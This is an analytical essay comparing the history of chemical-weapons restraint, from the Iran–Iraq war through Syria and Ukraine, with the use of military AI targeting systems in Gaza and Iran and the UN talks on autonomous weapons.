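Ethiopia could not test Devereaux's claim that gas is useful mainly against unprotected troops, but the Iran–Iraq war comes close, because Iranian protection improved during the fighting. Iran bought masks in West Germany and got Soviet protective equipment through Syria. A prisoner told the Iraqis that by the later years every Iranian battalion had a chemical officer. If Devereaux is right, Iraq should have used less gas, but it used more, added nerve agents, and sent its own infantry forward in protective suits straight after the gas. In April 1988 Iraq retook the al-Faw peninsula in 36 hours.

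Devereaux's argument still has some support, however. Asadzade thinks better Iranian defences were one reason Iraq turned to civilians, who had none. Iraq also had more troops by 1988, so gas was not the only reason for its victories. But Iran's leaders took gas very seriously. Ayatollah Khomeini's letter accepting a ceasefire that July cited Iraq's chemical weapons and "our inability to neutralize them". Hashemi Rafsanjani, then acting commander-in-chief, said Iran could have done nothing if Iraq had treated the city of Tabriz like Halabja. Rafsanjani had pressed for the ceasefire and had an interest in making it look unavoidable, but Khomeini's letter supports his account.

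### What the Security Council said

Iran complained to the UN in November 1983. In March 1984 Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent specialists, who confirmed the use of mustard gas and tabun, so lack of evidence was no longer the obstacle to stopping Iraq. He sent further missions in 1986 and 1987, and three in 1988.

The Security Council's language grew stronger very slowly. Resolution 582 of February 1986, its first to mention chemical weapons, objected to their use but did not say who had used them. A month later, the Council said that Iraqi forces had, but it did so in a declaration, which has less legal weight than a resolution. Resolution 612, adopted in May 1988 after Halabja, condemned the use of gas and called on both sides to refrain from it. That resolution took two weeks to negotiate and five minutes to pass, according to Zanders in The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian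 Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*.

The Security Council went furthest in Resolution 620 (text reproduced by the ICRC), which it adopted on 26 August 1988, six days after the ceasefire. It condemned the use of gas "resolutely" and noted that attacks on Iranians had become "more intense and frequent", which left little doubt about who was responsible. It also promised to consider "appropriate and effective measures" if anyone used gas in future. The resolution did not mention the Kurds, although Iraq was still gassing them that week.

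### American help, and the attempt to blame Iran

Western governments saw Iraq as a barrier against revolutionary Iran. The United States knew about the gas and still gave Iraq imagery and maps of Iranian troop movements, supply sites and air defences. Asadzade considers this help instrumental in the 1988 attacks. Brill accepts that Washington knew far more than it admitted, but thinks it had little or no power to change Iraq's behaviour because Saddam deeply distrusted the United States. Even so, Washington could have withheld the intelligence.

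A week after Halabja, the US State Department suggested that Iran might also have fired chemical shells there. Later versions of the claim were that Iranian troops killed most of the victims with hydrogen cyanide, which Iraq supposedly did not possess. Zanders rejects this account in The Trench. The symptoms that suggested cyanide could have come from a nerve agent, and tabun can release cyanide when it breaks down. Killing thousands with such a volatile gas would have taken large numbers of rocket launchers, stocks near the front and trained crews, and there is hardly any sign that Iran had them. An Iraqi military intelligence telex of April 1988 refers to "the Iraqi chemical attack on Halabja". Brill examined captured files and found nothing in them blaming Iran.

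Zanders suggests that the United States may have made the claim because Iran was winning sympathy as a victim and because Washington wanted the Security Council to impose an arms embargo on Iran.

### Did Iran use gas as well?

American and Iraqi records both date Iran's chemical weapons programme to 1983. Iran later declared that it had made 24 tons of mustard agents in 1987 and 1988 but had never put them into weapons. The claim that it never put them into weapons looks false, because in 2011 and 2012 Libyan rebels found 517 artillery shells and eight aircraft bombs with Persian markings, all filled with mustard gas. Iran might have captured the shells from Iraq, but its ground forces never overran an Iraqi airfield where they could have taken the bombs.

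Whether Iran used gas in battle is harder to judge. In the Wilson Center's *Part III*, Brill finds Iraqi intelligence reports of six Iranian mustard attacks between April 1987 and May 1988, plus one with phosgene and one with an unidentified gas. Zanders is sceptical of the records and adds that "a few munitions do not make a warfare capacity". UN specialists examined injured Iraqi soldiers in 1987 and could not tell whose gas had hurt them. Iraq often gassed its own men by accident, and a unit might well have preferred to blame the enemy. But the reports were secret and written to inform Iraqi commanders, with no attempt to exaggerate the threat. Small-scale Iranian use late in the war seems likely.

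Saddam and his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, both said that Iran had used gas first, which would have released Iraq from the Geneva Protocol under its reservations. Iraq's own intelligence files don't help that legal case. They list only four Iranian uses before April 1987, all of tear gas and none earlier than 1983. Iran's chemical arsenal also failed to deter Iraq, presumably because it was too small. Iraqi intelligence feared a gas attack on Baghdad, yet Iraq's heaviest use of gas came afterwards.

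### Why Iraq held back in 1991

In January and February 1991 a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had plenty of gas but did not use it on coalition troops. One explanation is that President George H. W. Bush had threatened a severe response, which Aziz later said the Iraqis understood as a nuclear threat. But Bush's warning also covered the destruction of Kuwait's oil wells, and Iraq set fire to those anyway.

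Others stress that the coalition had masks and suits, that its aircraft had crippled Iraqi communications and artillery, and that the ground war lasted only 100 hours. A third possibility is that Saddam was saving gas for a final defence of his regime, but the coalition never marched on Baghdad. He is unlikely to have turned against gas itself, because US inspectors who searched Iraq after 2003 concluded that Iraqi helicopters had dropped sarin in March 1991 on Shia rebels, who had neither gas nor masks.

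### Did the response depend on the victims?

In their paper *A Conditional Norm*, Tezcür and Horschig argue that outsiders react strongly to gas only when they regard the victims as belonging to the civilised world. They test this by process tracing, following the decisions in each case to see whether the suspected cause influenced them. They study colonial wars between the world wars and later civil wars in the Middle East, using archives and documents in the original languages. They conclude that the ban has always depended on a "hierarchy of victims".

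The record in Yemen and Iraq fits this explanation well, but it also fits a simpler one based on alliances. Iraq had many foreign backers while Iran had few, and the Yemeni royalists had no seat at the UN. No army has gassed Western troops or civilians since 1925, so there is no case that would separate the two explanations. The nearest substitute that Horschig and Tezcür offer is the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England in 2018. Western governments quickly expelled dozens of Russian diplomats, whereas credible but unproven reports of gas attacks in Darfur, in western Sudan, in 2016 led to no investigation. But an attack on the territory of a NATO member would have prompted a strong reaction whoever the victim was.

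They also concede that the ban does not explain every case of restraint. They suggest that France did not use gas in Algeria in the 1950s because it was already militarily superior and did not need it.

### A stronger law and its record

The attacks eventually led to better law. In 1987 the UN General Assembly gave the Secretary-General a standing mandate, which U Thant had lacked, to investigate alleged chemical attacks, and resolution 620 endorsed it. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris, reaffirmed the Protocol and called for a complete ban, though they did not name Iraq. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993. It bans possession as well as use, covers civil wars, and has its own inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its 193 parties had destroyed all their declared stocks by July 2023. Egypt is one of four states that have not ratified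 it.

Syria was the first severe test. In August 2013 sarin killed at least 350 civilians near Damascus by a British estimate and 1,429 by an American one. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* describes how the United States threatened air strikes, and how a deal with Russia then obliged Syria to join the Convention and give up its chemical weapons. No earlier user of gas had faced anything comparable. But Syria kept part of its arsenal and went on using chlorine and sarin. The United States launched strikes in 2017 and 2018 to punish individual attacks, but they did not end the war or remove the government. From 2020 OPCW investigators formally blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. The Clingendael Spectator argues that chemical weapons became routine for the armed forces in Syria, while the rest of the world continued to treat them as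 exceptional.

Russia's war in Ukraine is the most recent large case. In 2024 and 2025 the OPCW found a riot-control gas, which the Convention forbids in warfare, in samples from the Ukrainian front. The United States has accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and in July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence described Russian use of chemicals as widespread. They said Russian soldiers were using gas to drive Ukrainians out of their trenches and shoot them. Ukraine has masks but no gas of its own, and its powerful allies have responded with sanctions.

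## Does the same pattern hold for military AI used against weaker opponents?

Only half of the pattern has appeared so far with military AI. Armies with advanced AI have used it heavily against weaker opponents in Gaza and Iran, as the history of gas would lead us to expect. But we see much less sign of restraint between equals. Russia and Ukraine use AI-assisted drones against each other, and the major powers have accepted very few limits on military AI.

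The inference from gas to AI has four steps:

1. States with gas mostly held back against enemies who could gas them in return, and fear of that reply was an important reason.
2. The fear disappears when the enemy has no gas and no ally willing to retaliate for it.
3. A ban that rests on this fear therefore protects peers and leaves everyone else exposed.
4. If the major powers limit military AI because each fears the others' AI, those limits will have the same gap.

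The claim about fear is open to dispute. Japan's two policies support it, but most of the earlier cases are consistent with Devereaux's rival explanation, that armies gave up gas against peers because it works badly against well-equipped forces. If he is right, we should expect no restraint between peers over AI, which is useful against almost anyone. Even if all four steps of the argument hold, weaker opponents might still be protected by something else, such as the ordinary laws of war or an outside power willing to act.

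### Who has argued something similar

In E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that autonomous weapons deepen the asymmetries of war. They draw on the legal scholar Paul Kahn, who holds that soldiers are justified in killing one another because each puts the other at risk. A weapon that removes one side from danger undermines that justification. Their argument concerns the morality of killing by individual combatants, whereas the inference from gas concerns what governments fear. A drone operator far from the battlefield runs no risk, but the operator's government may still fear the enemy's drones.

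Bode and Huelss also observe that most countries calling for a ban on autonomous weapons are developing countries. Many have experienced invasion or intervention by richer states and are most at risk from the technology. Their position is closer to that of Ethiopia, which Italy attacked with chemical weapons when it could not respond in kind.

*What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* (Herzog, 2026) describes a much older weapons ban. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a church assembly, prohibited the use of crossbows against Christians because of the injuries they caused. Herzog writes about weapons norms in general, but the phrase "against Christians" shows that some bans covered only insiders from the start.

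Much writing on AI arms control focuses on a different danger. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that accidents and miscalculation could set off an escalating war. An agreement between rival powers could reduce that danger while doing nothing to protect people who have no such weapons.

### Gaza and Iran

The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that an Israeli army system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Hamas had no comparable system. The magazine's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, some of whom said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender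 as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The officers were anonymous and no independent body has examined the system, so the error rate in particular is uncertain.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, an AI targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. On the same day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed at least 123 children. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a UN mission that reported 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

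The most detailed explanation comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), those officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline goes further than the officials did, since they listed AI as only one of several causes. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same investigation, also mentions outdated data and satellite images alongside Maven.

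EconoTimes reports that Bloomberg found Maven had recommended the school site as a target, and that the retired American general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). All three could be right, because software can process old data correctly, recommend a school, and pass the recommendation to an officer who approves it. It matters how much that officer checked, and only the Pentagon's files are likely to show this.

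The Pentagon opened an inquiry into the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military held up a related intelligence review. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes members of Congress pressing for the results in July, but Newsweek reports that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. President Trump had blamed Iran for the strike, much as the State Department had tried to spread the blame for Halabja.

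Strong states have used military AI against weaker opponents in Gaza and Iran. These cases don't show that weakness was the reason, because neither offers a stronger enemy for comparison, as Japan's case did. The United States has not fought a peer since it acquired Maven, and there is little reason to think it would switch the system off in a war with China.

### Ukraine, Russia and nuclear command

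Ukraine and Russia are peers in drones, though perhaps not in much else. Each makes them in very large numbers and can copy what the other tries. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have added software that can keep a drone on its target after the link fails. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), a paper from the Finnish research institute FIIA, lists the ability to operate under jamming among the advantages claimed by states developing autonomous weapons.

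Sources disagree on whether fully autonomous weapons are already in use there. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* refers to their use in the war, but the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use by August 2026, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). The disagreement is probably partly about definitions. A drone chooses its own target if it searches a field and picks a tank, but not if it only follows a tank its pilot has chosen.

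On either count, fear of retaliation in kind has not produced restraint. One could defend the retaliation explanation by pointing out that neither side had much to lose by going first. In 1940 Germany could expect Britain not to use gas unless Germany did, whereas nobody in Ukraine or Russia expects the other side to hold back a useful drone. Devereaux's explanation fits more easily, because drones work well against a modern army and gas mostly does not. The Russian army uses riot-control gas on Ukrainian troops, who cannot reply with gas, but it also uses drones on them even though they reply with drones every day.

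The best example of restraint between peers concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use them. The understanding is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It also had a different purpose from a promise not to use gas first, because a faulty AI system could bring disaster on its owner whatever the enemy did.

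A year later, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives the result as 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, while the United Nations press service gives 118 to 9. The United States, Russia and France voted against it. A vote against the resolution does not necessarily mean that a country rejects human control, since France and the United States had promised in 2022, together with Britain, to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions.

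Weaker promises on military AI in general are losing support. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, signed a statement of principles at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, which SIPRI dates to February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed such a statement, according to CIGI. The major powers have therefore made less progress than they had by 1925, when they had at least agreed on a text.

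### Where the comparison with gas may fail

**The use of military AI is harder to detect than gas because it leaves no recognisable injuries.** A doctor in Yemen could identify mustard gas burns, but nobody can tell from a crater whether software picked the target. Even the company that made the software may not know. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly ran within Maven. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, could not say what part, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike.

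The laws of war judge an attack mainly by its target, its expected harm and the precautions taken, which limits how much this difference matters. The UN mission could reach a view on Minab without settling what the software did. But outsiders would find it very hard to enforce a rule specifically about AI, and a state could break it without anyone noticing. In that respect, victims of a bad AI system are worse off than the Ethiopians, who had photographs as evidence.

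Italy and Iraq broke a treaty against using gas that they had joined, whereas no treaty bans AI targeting systems. Their violations might therefore tell us little about military AI, on which states have promised almost nothing. The counterargument is that general law already applies. Even Russia, which opposes new rules, told a UN meeting in September 2026 that humanitarian law is "fully applicable" to weapons that use AI, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

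Gas attacks in Ethiopia violated an existing standard. Military AI has no specific ban, so its early use against weak opponents, including the strikes in Gaza and Iran, may help to set one. Bode and Huelss argue that military practice shapes norms even when nobody discusses them. They think access to drones made targeted killing seem acceptable to some states. The ICRC (2026) likewise sees armies loosening the limits on where they use autonomous weapons and what they target.

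Bode and Huelss's example of the American Patriot air-defence system complicates the idea that acceptance of a weapon depends on whom it kills. In 2003, a Patriot battery in Iraq mistook a British Tornado aircraft for a missile and shot it down, although a human had to approve the launch. A Pentagon advisory panel found that the system had too much autonomy. According to Bode and Huelss, the accident did not lead anyone to question the use of the Patriot, even though the victims were from a close ally.

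**The most serious objection to comparing military AI with chemical weapons is that AI might spare civilians.** Gas drifts, while supporters of AI say it can make attacks more precise. The United States argued in 2018 that autonomous weapons could make it easier to obey humanitarian law, and Russia made a similar claim in September 2026. If the claim is true, limits on military AI could leave people in weaker countries less safe.

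Precision does not help, however, if the target is wrong, as it was at Minab. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Speed adds to the problem because an army that can propose 1,000 targets a day may not have enough people to check them. Defenders of military AI can answer that humans make the same mistakes without it. In 1999, American planners working from poor maps bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. We would need error rates for strikes with and without AI to settle this, but armies that hold such figures have not published them.

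Ethiopian workshops could not have made mustard gas in quantity, but small states and armed groups can buy or build drones. In 2016, Azerbaijan reportedly used an Israeli Harop, a drone that can attack autonomously, to hit a bus of Armenian volunteers, killing seven. If such weapons spread widely enough, many more opponents will be able to retaliate in kind.

Iran's experience weakens that hope. Iran is one of the world's leading makers of attack drones, but this did not stop the United States from using Maven against it. Cheap drones can do real damage, but they do not provide the satellites, data and missile stocks needed to strike 1,000 targets in a day. Iran's small stock of mustard gas similarly failed to deter Iraq in the 1980s. In Ukraine, where the two sides are matched, the ability to retaliate has led to more drones.

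### What rules the history favours, and what the UN has agreed

The history of gas warfare suggests four rules for military AI. A state's duties should apply regardless of what its enemy does or has signed. They should also cover internal wars and people whose governments are outside the treaty. Armies should keep records of how they use AI, and outsiders should be able to start an investigation without the accused state's permission.

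The main UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026 an expert group drafted elements for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), does quite well on the first two rules and badly on the others.

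| Rule | Failure with gas | December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Duties without reciprocity | Reservations released a state once its enemy broke the ban | Largely met: no such condition, and some uses banned "in all circumstances" |
| Internal wars and non-parties | Kurds and Yemeni royalists had no treaty protection | Partly met: covers internal wars and refers to customary law, but gives non-parties no new rights |
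| Records of AI use | Egypt could deny its attacks, and evidence came late | Not met: no duty to keep records |
| Investigation from outside | U Thant would not investigate without the parties' consent | Not met: only "internal mechanisms" of the state concerned |

Later versions differed on traceability. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) records that participants in an online consultation in January 2026 noted that agreed language on traceability was missing. The July draft required autonomous weapons to be traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). That would help an investigator if the army handed over the data.

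The same paper proposes two further limits. One is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because police and security forces might otherwise use them too. Domestic use matters because governments also attack their own people, as Iraq did when it gassed the Kurds. The other limit would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. An autonomous weapon working from old information might still attack it.

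The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but welcomes its requirement of human control and judgement. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations.

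In November the parties met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on AI weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, says a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028 but gradually backed down. At 3:30 on the last morning, "negotiate" became "elaborate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared. The parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Løvold favours a treaty, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

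The December draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Lavender and Maven, the systems used in Gaza and Iran, propose targets for people to approve, so even a strong version of the draft would have left them out. The UN holds separate talks on military AI in general, but the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the June meeting in those talks as an informal exchange, which the United States did not attend.

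States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have another route. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, 65 parties to the Convention could call a negotiating conference open to all states, and Human Rights Watch counts 70 parties in favour of negotiations. But the best-armed states might stay away, leaving a treaty among countries that were unlikely to use the weapons on anyone weaker. The treaty could still have some influence on the others, as the Geneva Protocol may have had on the United States before the country ratified it.
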